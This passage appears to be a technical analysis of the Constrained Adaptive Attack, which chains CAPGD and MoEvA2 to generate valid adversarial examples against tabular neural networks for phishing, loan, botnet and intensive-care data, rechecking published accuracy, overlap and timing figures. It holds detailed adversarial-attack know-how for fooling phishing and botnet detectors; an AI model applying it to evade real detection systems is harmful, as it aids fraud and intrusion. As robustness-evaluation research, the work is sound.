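| Attack without gradients | Square Attack | MoEvA2 |
| Iterations per gradient run | 100 | 10 |
| Queries per record without gradients | Up to 5,000 | About 10,000 |
| Loss | Cross-entropy and DLR | Cross-entropy minus penalties |
| Input to each stage | Survivors of the stage before | Survivors of the stage before |
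| Conditions for success | Wrong class, within ε | Wrong class, within ε, valid |

CAA has no counterpart to FAB-T. A counterpart would search for the smallest valid change that flips the prediction, which is how *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* formulates the problem.

CAA also lacks a second loss like the one AutoAttack uses to guard against extreme model probabilities. Such probabilities could weaken both of CAA's stages. CAPGD would lose the classification part of its gradient and follow only the penalties. MoEvA2 ranks candidates by the model's probability, so if that probability rounds to 1 for every candidate in the population, the search cannot tell which of them is closest to fooling the model.

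The published DLR loss cannot fill this gap because it needs at least three classes, and AutoAttack's variant needs four, while the models in the CAA studies have two. TabularBench nevertheless lists "dlr" as an option for CAPGD's loss. The difference between the two raw scores, z_wrong − z_y, is defined for two classes and doesn't flatten out as the probability approaches 1. Croce and Hein tested it on images as the CW loss and found that it did about as well as DLR on most models but up to 21% worse on some. They warn that extreme rescaling could still defeat it. A tester who sees probabilities very close to 0 or 1 could rerun both stages on raw scores.

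AutoAttack has no separate validity check because image attacks hardly need one. An image attack can use a simple formula to move any point back into the permitted region, so every point it visits is a possible image within ε of the original. Nobody has such a formula for an arbitrary set of tabular rules, so CAA has to check validity afterwards.

### The algorithm step by step

CAA takes the original records with their correct classes, the model, the constraints Ω and the limit ε. It builds a list of output records, X′, as follows.

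1. It scores every original. Records that the model already misclassifies go straight into X′, and the others become candidates.
2. It runs CAPGD on all the candidates.
3. It checks each result. An attack has succeeded if the changed record satisfies Ω, the model assigns it to the wrong class, and it lies within ε of its own original.
4. It puts the successful records into X′ and removes their originals from the candidates.
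5. It runs MoEvA2 on the remaining candidates, then checks and sorts the results in the same way.
6. It adds the originals of the final survivors to X′.

X′ then contains one record for every original. Robust accuracy is the share of X′ that the model classifies correctly, because the only records it still classifies correctly are those that survived both attacks. A tester can also run another model on X′ to see whether the same changes fool it.

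The published pseudocode omits some details needed to implement it. It appends records to X′ as they succeed, so X′ loses the original order and an implementation has to track which label belongs to which record. The pseudocode also handles only one result per original, but MoEvA2 returns a population of about 200, so an implementation has to choose among them. The safest rule is to check the whole population and accept any member that meets all three conditions, because picking the candidate with the lowest probability for the correct class could select an invalid record over a valid adversarial example.

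The distance check is essential for MoEvA2, which minimises distance without enforcing the limit and can return candidates well beyond it. The pseudocode in the 2023 preprint checks only the constraints and the prediction, but the experiments probably checked distance too. The preprint and the main study report identical MoEvA2 results, including confidence intervals, for the three phishing networks they share, and accepting records beyond ε should have lowered the preprint's robust accuracies.

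The constraint check assumes that the original records satisfy the constraints, but a test loan in LCLD could have a feature outside the bounds taken from the training set. If the attacker cannot change that feature, every altered version of the loan is also invalid, so no attack on it can succeed, which raises the measured robust accuracy. This must be rare with 915,000 training loans, but it could matter for a small dataset. Checking the unaltered records against Ω before the attack takes almost no time.

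TabularBench accepts one set of constraints to guide the attack and another for the final check. A tester can omit constraints from the first set and keep them in the second. This simulates an attacker who doesn't know those constraints but whose records still have to satisfy them.

CAPGD's default margin, which leaves room for repair, is 0.05 when it runs by itself and 0.01 when it runs as part of CAA, so the two runs are not quite the same attack. ConstrainedAutoAttack has settings for the number of iterations, generations and offspring, but none for MoEvA2's population size. A tester who wants a larger population can apparently build the chain with ConstrainedMultiAttack, a more general class that takes any list of two or more attacks on the same model and gives each attack only the records that the earlier ones failed to break.

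### An example with 1,000 phishing addresses

The counts below show how 1,000 phishing addresses move through the chain for the TabTransformer network on the URL phishing data. They are the main study's published averages over five runs, scaled to that total.

| Stage | Records received | Records broken | Still correctly classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1,000 | – | 936 |
| CAPGD | 936 | 827 | 109 |
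| MoEvA2 | 109 | 20 | 89 |

The network misclassifies 64 of the 1,000 addresses without any attack. CAPGD breaks 827 of the other 936, leaving only 109 for the slow evolutionary search. After both attacks, robust accuracy is 8.9%.

MoEvA2 looks weak here because it is run only on difficult records. When Simonetto and colleagues ran it on all 936 records, it broke 754. CAPGD can break about 93 of the remaining 182, while MoEvA2 can break 20 of the records that CAPGD misses. In this setting, CAPGD contributes more to both the success and the speed of the combination.

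The example also shows that the two attacks are far from failing independently. MoEvA2 on its own fails on 182 of 936 records, or 19%. If its failures were unrelated to CAPGD's, it would also fail on about 19% of the records that survive CAPGD, which is 21 records, but it fails on 89. Multiplying the failure rates of two attacks is therefore not a reliable way to estimate what a combination would leave. Some of the 89 records may have no valid adversarial example within ε, and others may have one that is hard for both kinds of search to reach. The counts cannot separate these cases.

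### Choosing the two components

Simonetto and colleagues chose CAPGD and MoEvA2 after comparing which records each attack could break. The comparison also included a third attack, BF*, which divides every numerical feature into 150 bins and searches the resulting graph of possible records. For each attack, they counted a record as broken if any of five runs with different seeds broke it, then added up the counts over all 20 settings.

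| Attacks that broke the record | Records |
|---|---|
| CAPGD and MoEvA2 | 5,299 |
| CAPGD, MoEvA2 and BF* | 953 |
| MoEvA2 only | 953 |
| CAPGD only | 477 |
| MoEvA2 and BF* | 357 |
| BF* only | 5 |
| CAPGD and BF* | 3 |
| Total | 8,047 |

The main study gives these numbers in a Venn diagram, and only the counts for a single attack also appear in its text. CAPGD's four regions in the diagram add up to 6,732 (477 + 5,299 + 953 + 3), which matches its total in the separate comparison with older gradient attacks (6,597 + 132 + 3).

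CAPGD therefore broke 6,732 of the 8,047 records, or 84%, and MoEvA2 broke 7,562, or 94%. Together they broke 8,042, all but the 5 that only BF* broke. BF* broke 1,318 in total, or 16%.

The figures of 477 and 953 understate what CAPGD and MoEvA2 each add to CAA, because they leave out records that BF* also broke, and CAA doesn't run BF*. Of the 8,042 records that the pair can break, a tester would miss 1,310 (953 + 357) by running only CAPGD and 480 by running only MoEvA2.

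Much of MoEvA2's contribution seems to come from two networks for the CTU botnet data, TabNet and VIME. The CTU test set has about 55,000 records, of which 0.74%, or roughly 407, are botnet traffic. If the study attacked all 407, MoEvA2 broke about 390 on TabNet and 220 on VIME in an average run. CAPGD broke none on either network. MoEvA2's successes on these two networks would make up nearly half of the 1,310. MoEvA2 adds much less on data with simpler rules.

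Pooling five runs also favors attacks that make random choices, because they get five chances to break each record. BF*'s results did not vary between runs in any setting, so it presumably broke the same records each time and gained nothing from the repetition. In a single run of each attack, BF* would probably break more than 5 records that CAPGD and MoEvA2 miss. That fits the result for the STG network for loans, the one setting where BF* beat CAA, leaving a robust accuracy of 53.0% against CAA's 53.6%.

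Even so, the case for leaving out BF* is strong. It doesn't handle relationships between features, so much of its search can lead to impossible records. It also took as long as 10,472 seconds in one setting, compared with 77 for MoEvA2. Simonetto and colleagues acknowledge that BF* would make CAA slightly more effective, but not enough to justify the time. But they measured BF* running on every record. As a last stage, it would run only on the records where the earlier attacks had failed, and the published times don't show how long that would take. A tester with one important model and time to spare could reasonably add it.

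### The earlier version with three stages

The first version of CAA, in the 2023 preprint, ran CPGD before the other two attacks. The attacks were meant to run in order of increasing computation. In the preprint's example, the TabTransformer network for loans, CPGD broke 17.3% of the attacked records and CAPGD a further 15.1%. The 65.5% given for MoEvA2 cannot be a share of the same total, because CAA as a whole reduced the network's accuracy from 70.6% to 13.5%, which means it broke 81% of the attacked records. MoEvA2 must therefore have added about 48%.

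CPGD was useful in that version because it was stronger than CAPGD on several networks. By 2024, CAPGD could successfully attack every record that CPGD could, so the new chain did not need both.

On URL, the RLN network's robust accuracy under CPGD was 21.7% in the 2023 paper and 92.8% in the 2024 paper. The network was almost certainly the same, since its clean accuracy (94.4%) and its robust accuracy under MoEvA2 (23.6 ± 0.5%) are identical in both papers. The perturbation limit and the number of iterations were also the same, so the difference must lie in how CPGD ran.

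Another result in the main study supports the suspicion that the 2023 attack did not follow the printed schedule. The schedule's ten steps cover at most 0.056. The full CAA had a limit of 0.25, more than four times as far, and still left the same network with a robust accuracy of 36.5%, so CPGD could hardly have reached 21.7% by following the schedule. Repair could not have made up the distance, because it cannot fix the relationships in URL and rounds whole numbers back towards their original values.

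A likely explanation is that the steps did not shrink in 2023. The schedule's first step is ε/10, or 0.05, and ten steps of that length are just enough to reach the limit. The steps may have stayed at that length because the code calculated the schedule for a much longer run, or because CPGD inherited a constant step from TorchAttacks, the library whose default settings the preprint used for its gradient attacks. Checking this would require the original code.

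Because the 2024 CPGD was so weak, comparing the whole chain's results on the networks that did not change is a better test of whether the chain still needs CPGD. On the phishing data, the three-stage version left 12.3% for RLN, 8.8% for TabTransformer and 49.2% for VIME, while the newer two-stage version left 10.8%, 8.9% and 49.5%. Removing CPGD made no noticeable difference on TabTransformer or VIME, and the newer chain was stronger on RLN. CAPGD's second start presumably made up for the loss.

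### What changes if MoEvA2 goes first

CAPGD and MoEvA2 attack each record separately, and nothing CAPGD does to a record affects the later search. If A is the set of records that CAPGD can break and B is the set that MoEvA2 can break, running both attacks in sequence breaks every record in A or B, whichever attack goes first. Random choices can cause small differences between runs in either order.

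The botnet results are consistent with this. CAPGD did not succeed on any record in the five CTU settings, so MoEvA2 received every record, as it did when it ran alone. In all five settings, robust accuracy is the same after CAA as after MoEvA2 alone.

The amount of work does depend on the order. Suppose the model correctly classifies N records. CAPGD breaks a of them at a cost of c per record, and MoEvA2 breaks b at a cost of m per record. The totals are:

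CAPGD first: N·c + (N − a)·m

MoEvA2 first: N·m + (N − b)·c

The best order starts with the attack that breaks the most records per unit of computation, so CAPGD should go first if a/c is greater than b/m. For each record, CAPGD calculates about 20 gradients and MoEvA2 makes about 10,000 predictions, so this condition almost always holds unless CAPGD breaks hardly any records.

For the 1,000 phishing addresses, running CAPGD first takes 936 × 20 = 18,720 gradients and 109 × 10,000 = 1.09 million predictions. Running MoEvA2 first takes 9.36 million predictions and 182 × 20 = 3,640 gradients. On botnet traffic the early gradients are wasted, but they add little to the computation the search needs.

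The order also affects which adversarial examples X′ contains. Both attacks succeed on most phishing and loan records, and X′ keeps the example from whichever attack ran first. CAPGD tries to maximize the loss, so its examples will often use most of the permitted distance and fool the model by a wide margin. MoEvA2 tries to keep the distance small as well as fool the model, so its population may include examples much closer to the original. The robust accuracy is the same either way, but a tester who wants to know how small a successful change can be should also run MoEvA2 on the records that CAPGD broke.

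### Starting the search from a near miss

When CAPGD fails, CAA discards its result and MoEvA2 starts from copies of the original record. Some of the discarded records may be close to success. One might fool the model while breaking a single rule, and another might satisfy all the rules but leave the probability of the correct class at 52%. MoEvA2 could start from these records instead, which optimisation researchers call a warm start.

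The tester would only need to replace some of the 200 copies of the original with the points that CAPGD visited. MoEvA2's selection step would not immediately discard a point that fools the model but breaks a constraint. The model assigns such a point a lower probability of the correct class than it assigns the original, so no copy of the original can dominate it. Crossover would then combine the point with copies of the original, undoing some of CAPGD's changes and keeping others. If only one change broke a constraint, a child that inherited all the others but not that one could be a valid adversarial example.

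A warm start also has risks. MoEvA2 normally starts from copies of the original because they satisfy every constraint, and many of CAPGD's points will not. CAPGD's points may also lie in the region where the gradient attack got stuck. If they filled the whole population, MoEvA2 would be more likely to fail on the same records as CAPGD, and CAA would lose some of the independence between the two attacks that makes combining them useful. Mixing CAPGD's points with copies of the original would preserve part of that independence.

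The second stage of *CaFA* already continues from the result of the first, using projection rather than evolutionary search. *CaFA* also makes smaller changes than earlier attacks and alters few features, so a failed record can be worth correcting. But its results do not show whether MoEvA2 would benefit from the result of an earlier attack.

The solver tested in 2021 is a less encouraging precedent. On botnet traffic, it made every PGD result valid, but none of them fooled the network. Unlike the solver, MoEvA2 would keep checking the model's prediction while it fixed rule violations, so it might do better from the same starting points.

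A fair experiment would run both versions on the same records that CAPGD failed to break, with the same number of predictions per record, and would repeat each search with several seeds. For each version, it should count the records that only that version breaks. If the warm start broke fewer records overall but many that the ordinary search missed, it would be best used as a third stage after the ordinary search.

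## How much attack success the combination adds

In the main study, Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA, its two components and BF* on all 20 settings, with the usual limit of 0.5 and networks trained without any defence. The table gives their published accuracies in percent. The last column is the lower of the CAPGD and MoEvA2 accuracies minus the CAA accuracy, which shows how many points further accuracy falls when both attacks are run instead of only the better one.

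| Dataset | Network | Clean | CAPGD | BF* | MoEvA2 | CAA | Gain over better part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 93.6 | 10.9 | 93.2 | 18.2 | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| URL | RLN | 94.4 | 12.6 | 93.8 | 23.6 | 10.8 | 1.8 |
| URL | VIME | 92.5 | 56.3 | 92.2 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 6.8 |
| URL | STG | 93.3 | 72.6 | 93.2 | 58.2 | 58.0 | 0.2 |
| URL | TabNet | 93.4 | 19.3 | 90.9 | 17.5 | 11.0 | 6.5 |
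| LCLD | TabTransformer | 69.5 | 27.1 | 61.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| LCLD | RLN | 68.3 | 0.2 | 38.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| LCLD | VIME | 67.0 | 2.6 | 52.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| LCLD | STG | 66.4 | 55.5 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.6 | 1.8 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 67.4 | 6.3 | 49.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| CTU | RLN | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 0.0 |
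| CTU | VIME | 95.1 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 40.8 | 40.8 | 0.0 |
| CTU | STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 0.0 |
| CTU | TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WIDS | TabTransformer | 75.5 | 48.0 | 67.7 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 2.1 |
| WIDS | RLN | 77.5 | 61.8 | 77.0 | 67.7 | 60.9 | 0.9 |
| WIDS | VIME | 72.3 | 51.4 | 71.2 | 59.4 | 50.3 | 1.1 |
| WIDS | STG | 77.6 | 65.1 | 77.5 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 1.3 |
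| WIDS | TabNet | 79.7 | 10.2 | 73.1 | 13.9 | 5.3 | 4.9 |

The 95% confidence intervals over the five seeds are below ±1 point, except in three cases on the VIME network: MoEvA2 on LCLD (±1.5), and MoEvA2 and CAA on CTU (±4.7 each).

### Results by dataset

Running both attacks helps most on URL, the phishing dataset, where it adds an average of 3.5 points to the better attack's success rate. CAPGD and MoEvA2 are about equally strong there, with average robust accuracies of 34.3% and 34.8% over the five networks, but they often break different addresses. Against the VIME network, each attack breaks about 36 of every 100 phishing addresses and the two together break 43, so each breaks about 7 that the other doesn't. Against STG, MoEvA2 breaks nearly every address that CAPGD does, so adding CAPGD gains only 0.2 points.

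On the loan data (LCLD), CAA leaves four of the five networks with less than 8% robust accuracy, while STG keeps 53.6%. Whether CAPGD or MoEvA2 is the stronger attack depends on the network. CAPGD leaves VIME with 2.6% and TabTransformer with 27.1%, while MoEvA2 leaves them with 24.1% and 10.7%. A tester who ran only CAPGD would conclude that TabTransformer is much more robust than VIME, and one who ran only MoEvA2 would conclude the opposite. CAA leaves them with 2.4% and 7.9%, so both are weak.

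CAPGD contributes nothing on CTU, the botnet data. CAA's figures there match MoEvA2's down to the confidence intervals, which suggests the two runs used the same seeds. The rules clearly obstruct CAPGD on some models. When Simonetto and colleagues kept only the 34 rules that cap bytes per packet and dropped the other 326, CAPGD reduced VIME's accuracy from 95.1% to 0.0% and TabNet's from 96.1% to 31.4%. It still had no success against STG, so the number of rules cannot be the whole explanation.

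On WIDS, the intensive-care dataset, CAPGD beats MoEvA2 by 3.7 to 11.2 points, and running MoEvA2 after CAPGD adds another 0.9 to 4.9 points of attack success. Four of the networks keep robust accuracies of 46% to 64%, while TabNet's falls to 5.3%.

In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues report CAA scores for the same 20 settings, and 19 of them are within 0.1 points of the main study's scores. The exception is STG on WIDS, which is 50.3% in *TabularBench* and 63.8% in the main study. The 50.3% is probably a copying error, because it is also the score for VIME in the neighbouring column, and the main study repeats 63.8% in its experiments with different attack budgets.

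The benchmark has a fifth dataset, with 17,584 Windows program files described by 24,222 features. CAA barely affected the five malware detectors trained on it. The largest drop was two points, from 99% to 97% on TabNet, and the paper calls the models completely robust. The perturbation limit could explain much of this result. Many of the features describe which libraries and functions a file imports. If these are yes-or-no columns coded as 0 and 1, changing one moves the input by a distance of 1, which is twice the limit. *TabularBench* has no separate CAPGD and MoEvA2 scores for this dataset, so the gain from combining them is unknown.

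### Checking the headline figures

According to the abstract of the main study, CAA lowers accuracy by up to 96.1 points more than CAPGD. This maximum comes from the TabNet network for CTU, where CAPGD never succeeds and MoEvA2 succeeds on every record, so combining the attacks adds nothing over MoEvA2 alone. The median gain over CAPGD across the 20 settings is about 2 points.

The abstract puts the largest gain over MoEvA2 at 21.9 points, but the body of the paper has 21.7. The published scores support the lower figure:

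24.1 − 2.4 = 21.7 (LCLD, VIME)

Rounding cannot explain the difference, since the unrounded scores can be at most 21.8 points apart. The June 2024 preprint by Simonetto and colleagues has the same mismatch. CAPGD alone leaves this network with 2.6%, so almost all of the 21.7 points come from CAPGD being the better attack here. The median gain over MoEvA2 is 3.9 points.

CAA's largest gain over BF* in the paper is 84.3 points, for the TabTransformer network on URL. BF* lowers that network's accuracy by only 0.4 points, and CAPGD alone beats BF* by 82.3 points.

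The abstract also reports that CAA outperforms all existing attacks in 17 of 20 settings. However, CAA lowers robust accuracy more than every other attack in only 14. The other three are RLN, VIME and TabNet on CTU, where CAA ties with MoEvA2. In the remaining three settings, BF* wins one, and no attack succeeds on any example in the other two. In the 2023 preprint, Simonetto and colleagues counted ties separately, reporting that CAA won in six of nine settings and tied on the three CTU networks. Counted the same way, the later result is 14 wins, 5 ties and 1 loss.

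The claim in the paper's introduction that MoEvA2 has the highest success rate across all datasets also needs qualifying. CAPGD is the stronger attack in 10 settings and MoEvA2 in 8, with 2 ties. MoEvA2 leaves a lower average robust accuracy only because of CTU. Over the other 15 settings, the average is 33.3% under CAPGD and 35.7% under MoEvA2.

### The gain over the better attack

A comparison with one component can make a combination look good simply because that component was a poor choice for the setting. A fairer test compares CAA with whichever component did better. If r is the robust accuracy under an attack, the gain is

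gain = min(r_CAPGD, r_MoEvA2) − r_CAA

For the VIME network on URL this is min(56.3, 56.5) − 49.5 = 6.8 points, the largest gain in the study. In order of size, the 20 gains are:

0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.8, 4.9, 6.5, 6.8

The median is the average of the tenth and eleventh values, (0.9 + 1.1) / 2 = 1.0 point. The mean is 33.0 / 20 = 1.65 points.

Apart from random variation between runs, the gain is the share of records that only the weaker attack can break. It cannot exceed the share that the better attack leaves unbroken, so a gain of a few percentage points can still be a large part of that remainder. On the TabNet network for WIDS, CAPGD leaves 10.2% of records unbroken and MoEvA2 breaks almost half of those, for a gain of 4.9 points. For VIME on URL, the gain is larger, at 6.8 points, but it is only 12% of the records that the better attack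 leaves unbroken.

Most of CAA's advantage over CAPGD or MoEvA2 alone comes from including whichever attack is stronger in a given setting. On average, CAA leaves robust accuracy 11.3 points lower than CAPGD does. A tester who knew which of the two attacks was stronger in each setting, and ran only that one, would get 9.6 of those points. CAA's average advantage over MoEvA2 is 5.3 points, and the same tester would get 3.7 of them.

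In practice, a tester doesn't know which attack will do better, and knowing the dataset or the architecture isn't always enough to tell. Each attack does better on some URL and LCLD networks, and CAPGD does better on at least one dataset for every architecture. Even a tester who knew in hindsight to use MoEvA2 on CTU and CAPGD everywhere else would measure an average robust accuracy of 41.3%, compared with 37.7% under CAA. Choosing the wrong attack can overstate robustness by much more. With CAPGD alone, TabNet looks like the second most robust of the five botnet detectors, at 96.1%, although MoEvA2 can fool it on every record.

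Gains of a few tenths of a point are too small to interpret. For example, the STG network's accuracy on URL is 58.2 ± 0.9% after MoEvA2 and 58.0 ± 0.8% after CAA. With the same random choices, adding CAPGD could not make the attack weaker, so a small gain is plausible, but its size is uncertain. In TabularBench, CAPGD also has a smaller default repair margin inside CAA than on its own. If the study used that default, some of the 0.2-point gains over CAPGD may come from the smaller margin rather than from MoEvA2.

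The gains were larger in the 2023 preprint than in 2024. The earlier CAA beat the best of its three components by up to 9.4 points, on both RLN and TabTransformer for URL, and the median gain over nine settings was 1.5. For the same nine settings in 2024, the largest gain was 6.8 points and the median was 0.2. On the phishing networks, the combination was about as strong as before, but CAPGD alone had improved. A stronger component leaves less for the combination to add, so a small gain over the better component does not mean the test is weak.

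### The setting where BF* does better

On the STG network for loans, CAPGD alone leaves accuracy at 55.5% and MoEvA2 alone leaves it at 55.4%. CAA, which combines them, lowers accuracy further but is still 0.6 points behind BF*. Running MoEvA2 for ten times as many generations doesn't close that gap.

STG is an exception because CAPGD and MoEvA2 do badly on it, although they defeat the other four loan networks almost completely. BF* lowers STG's accuracy by 13.4 points, which is within its range of 8.4 to 29.4 points on the other four. STG's gates can switch off many of its inputs, so a search over coarse steps in the remaining features may work better on it than small changes to many features. The study did not test this explanation.

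Simonetto and colleagues attribute the 0.6 points to the records that only BF* could break. Their overlap counts include only 5 such records. Five is 0.6% of about 830, but the LCLD test set has about 61,000 bad loans, so the study must have attacked a sample. The total number of broken records also implies this. If CAA had attacked all 61,000 loans on the RLN network alone, it would have broken about 41,700, but the overlap counts for all 20 settings add up to only 8,047.

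The paper's description of its experiments gives no sample size. For a random sample of 830 loans, a robust accuracy of 53.6% would have a sampling error of about 3.4 points either way, which the published intervals do not include. Comparisons between attacks on the same loans are more precise, but a lead of five records is still small.

The lead may be narrow, but it lowers the upper bound on worst-case robust accuracy for this sample to 53.0%. If a tester has also run attacks outside CAA, the records those attacks broke count as failures too.

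### Reporting a CAA result

The final robust accuracy does not show which attack caused the drop in accuracy. The TabNet network for WIDS is a useful example because both stages contribute to the drop.

| Step | Share of all tested records | Share of records the stage received |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified before the attack | 79.7% | – |
| Broken by CAPGD | 69.5% | 87% |
| Broken by MoEvA2 | 4.9% | 48% |
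| Correctly classified after both | 5.3% | – |

MoEvA2 breaks 48% of the records that CAPGD could not break, and 83% of all the correctly classified records when it attacks the full set. A report should state which records each percentage refers to, and preferably give the counts as well, because such figures easily become confusing. In the 2023 preprint, the shares for the two gradient attacks add up to 32.4%, but another passage about the same example gives 43.3%.

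*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports separate results for unattacked data, CAPGD and CAA. Subtracting the CAA score from the CAPGD score gives the contribution of the second stage. To calculate CAA's gain over the better of its two component attacks, a tester also needs to run MoEvA2 on every correctly classified record. This takes a lot of computation, but it is necessary to support a claim that the combination itself helps.

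The number of seeds matters most where the attack's success comes mainly from MoEvA2. On the VIME network for CTU, a confidence interval of ±4.7 over five runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 5 points between single runs, so one run could easily leave an accuracy of 36% or 46%. A report should give the mean, the spread and the number of records successfully attacked in at least one run. It should also list the seeds, the norm and the limit, because the defaults are unreliable. For CAA, the TabularBench documentation gives two default seeds, "None" in the code signature and 0 in the description below it, and two default limits, 8/255 and 0.3.

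Robust accuracy also does not show why an attack failed. The altered versions of a record may have broken a constraint, exceeded the perturbation limit or left the prediction unchanged, and each outcome raises the score equally. The main results table does not separate these outcomes, so it cannot show whether CAPGD failed on CTU because its records were invalid or because they did not fool the models. TabularBench includes one tool that measures success with the constraints enforced and another that calculates the penalty for each constraint. A tester can use them to report what share of CAPGD's results are valid and which constraints the invalid ones break most often.

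This validity rate can be misleading for MoEvA2 because some unchanged copies of the original record usually remain in the population to the end. Almost every search can therefore return a valid record, even if it never comes close to fooling the model. It is more informative to count the survivors for which some candidate fooled the model but broke a rule or exceeded the limit, and to report the two reasons separately.

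## How much running time the combination saves

CAA runs CAPGD first so that the slow evolutionary search has fewer records to attack. The time saved depends mainly on how many records CAPGD successfully attacks, so it varies greatly from one model to another.

### A simple cost model

Let T_G be the time CAPGD needs for all the records that the model classifies correctly, and T_M the time MoEvA2 needs for the same records. Let s be the share of them that survives CAPGD. If the search takes equally long for every record, then

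T_CAA ≈ T_G + s·T_M

MoEvA2 alone takes T_M, so CAA is faster when T_G + s·T_M is less than T_M. Rearranged, the condition is

1 − s > T_G / T_M

The left side is the share of records that CAPGD breaks, and the right side is its running time as a fraction of MoEvA2's. The value of s is robust accuracy under CAPGD divided by clean accuracy, both of which are published. For the TabTransformer network on the URL phishing data, s is 10.9 / 93.6, or 12%, so CAPGD breaks 88 records in 100. CAPGD takes about 1 second on this data and MoEvA2 takes 75, so breaking 2 records in 100 would be enough for running CAPGD first to save time.

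MoEvA2 also takes longest relative to CAPGD on that network. Simonetto and colleagues describe CAPGD as 75 times faster than MoEvA2 without saying that this is the best case. Over all 20 settings, MoEvA2 takes 1,696 seconds and CAPGD 73, a ratio of 23. The 75 is also imprecise because the study gives durations in whole seconds, so "1 second" could mean anything from 0.5 to 1.5.

In individual settings, T_G / T_M ranges from 1.3% to 9.2%, which is higher than model computation alone would explain. By a common rule of thumb, one gradient takes as much computation as three predictions, so CAPGD's 20 gradients per record are equivalent to 60 predictions, or 0.6% of MoEvA2's 10,000. CAPGD probably spends much of its time on other work, such as calculating penalties and repairing records.

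### Predicted and measured times

The table sets the model's predictions beside the durations in the main study, in seconds. BF* is the rival graph search.

| Dataset | Network | Survive CAPGD | CAPGD | MoEvA2 | CAA, predicted | CAA, measured | BF* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 12% | 1 | 75 | 10 | 17 | 33 |
| URL | RLN | 13% | 1 | 74 | 11 | 19 | 27 |
| URL | VIME | 61% | 2 | 70 | 45 | 51 | 32 |
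| URL | STG | 78% | 2 | 90 | 72 | 73 | 58 |
| URL | TabNet | 21% | 8 | 165 | 42 | 58 | 444 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 39% | 5 | 124 | 53 | 83 | 154 |
| LCLD | RLN | 0.3% | 1 | 50 | 1 | 10 | 147 |
| LCLD | VIME | 4% | 1 | 49 | 3 | 13 | 149 |
| LCLD | STG | 84% | 3 | 60 | 53 | 57 | 191 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 9% | 4 | 68 | 10 | 23 | 754 |
| CTU | TabTransformer | 100% | 4 | 98 | 102 | 110 | 371 |
| CTU | RLN | 100% | 9 | 98 | 107 | 112 | 12 |
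| CTU | VIME | 100% | 4 | 107 | 111 | 116 | 924 |
| CTU | STG | 100% | 5 | 105 | 110 | 119 | 548 |
| CTU | TabNet | 100% | 7 | 157 | 164 | 182 | 816 |
| WIDS | TabTransformer | 64% | 3 | 65 | 44 | 49 | 440 |
| WIDS | RLN | 80% | 3 | 52 | 44 | 49 | 2,520 |
| WIDS | VIME | 71% | 2 | 48 | 36 | 41 | 1,406 |
| WIDS | STG | 84% | 3 | 64 | 57 | 59 | 1,888 |
| WIDS | TabNet | 13% | 5 | 77 | 15 | 25 | 10,472 |

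The model correctly predicts which settings CAA saves time in, but CAA took longer than predicted in every setting, by a median of about 8 seconds. The explanations below are inferences, since the study doesn't break down CAA's running time.

On the RLN network for loans, only about 3 in 1,000 records survive CAPGD, so the search has almost nothing to do, yet CAA takes 10 seconds. Starting the search probably takes several seconds however few records it receives, because the program has to launch parallel processes and give each one a copy of the model. MoEvA2's running time alone also includes this startup time, so the formula wrongly shrinks it along with the number of records. The error should then be largest where CAPGD breaks the most records. Outside the botnet data (CTU), the error is 7 to 16 seconds where fewer than a quarter of the records survive, and 1 to 6 seconds where more than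 60% do.

Parallel processing could add to the error. TabularBench runs MoEvA2 as 32 parallel jobs by default, and the study's machine had 32 processor cores for the task. Suppose there are 640 records and each job searches one record at a time. To search all 640, each job handles 20 records. If only two records survive CAPGD, two jobs do one search each while the other 30 sit idle, so the search takes 1/20 of the full time rather than the 1/320 that the formula gives.

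Neither effect explains the CTU results. Every CTU record reaches MoEvA2, so CAA should take as long as running the two attacks separately, but it takes 5 to 18 seconds longer. The chain may be slow at checking results against CTU's 360 rules. A start-up cost of the size seen elsewhere also doesn't account for the extra 30 seconds on the TabTransformer loan network.

Older measurements suggest that much of the excess comes from the code and could be avoided. The three-stage chain in the 2023 preprint ran on the same type of machine. On three CTU networks, the whole chain took 115, 116 and 117 seconds, no longer than the sums of its attacks' separate times, which were 115, 118 and 124 seconds.

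### Checking the published speed claims

Simonetto and colleagues report that CAA is up to five times faster than MoEvA2. It reaches that speed-up on the RLN loan network, where the time falls from 50 seconds to 10, but the median speed-up over the 20 settings is only about 1.3 times. Across all the settings, CAA takes 1,266 seconds in total, 25% less than MoEvA2. Repeating the whole study, with five seeds per setting, would take 2 hours 21 minutes with MoEvA2 and about 36 minutes less with CAA.

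CAA takes 54% less time than MoEvA2 on URL, 47% less on LCLD and 27% less on WIDS (the intensive-care data), but 13% more on CTU.

The claim that CAA is up to 418 times faster than BF* comes from TabNet on WIDS, where BF* takes almost three hours and CAA takes 25 seconds. BF* is faster than CAA in three other settings, including RLN on CTU, where it takes 12 seconds and CAA takes 112. But in each of the three, BF* lowers accuracy by 0.3 points or less. Speed is little advantage when an attack finds almost nothing, and the same caution applies to CAPGD on CTU.

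The paper's limitations section says that CAA can take longer than MoEvA2, but by less than 14%. Its own durations contradict this limit:

| CTU network | MoEvA2 (s) | CAA (s) | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 98 | 110 | 12% |
| RLN | 98 | 112 | 14% |
| VIME | 107 | 116 | 8% |
| STG | 105 | 119 | 13% |
| TabNet | 157 | 182 | 16% |

RLN's overhead could be below 14% once rounding is taken into account, but TabNet's is at least 15% however the underlying figures were rounded. CAA needs an extra 74 seconds over the five networks. CAPGD's running time accounts for only 29 of those seconds, so a better implementation could probably remove more than half of the overhead. According to the same section, CAA is faster in four out of five settings, but in the table it is faster in 15 of 20, or three out of four, and by only 3 seconds in two of those 15.

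### Why robust models take longest to test

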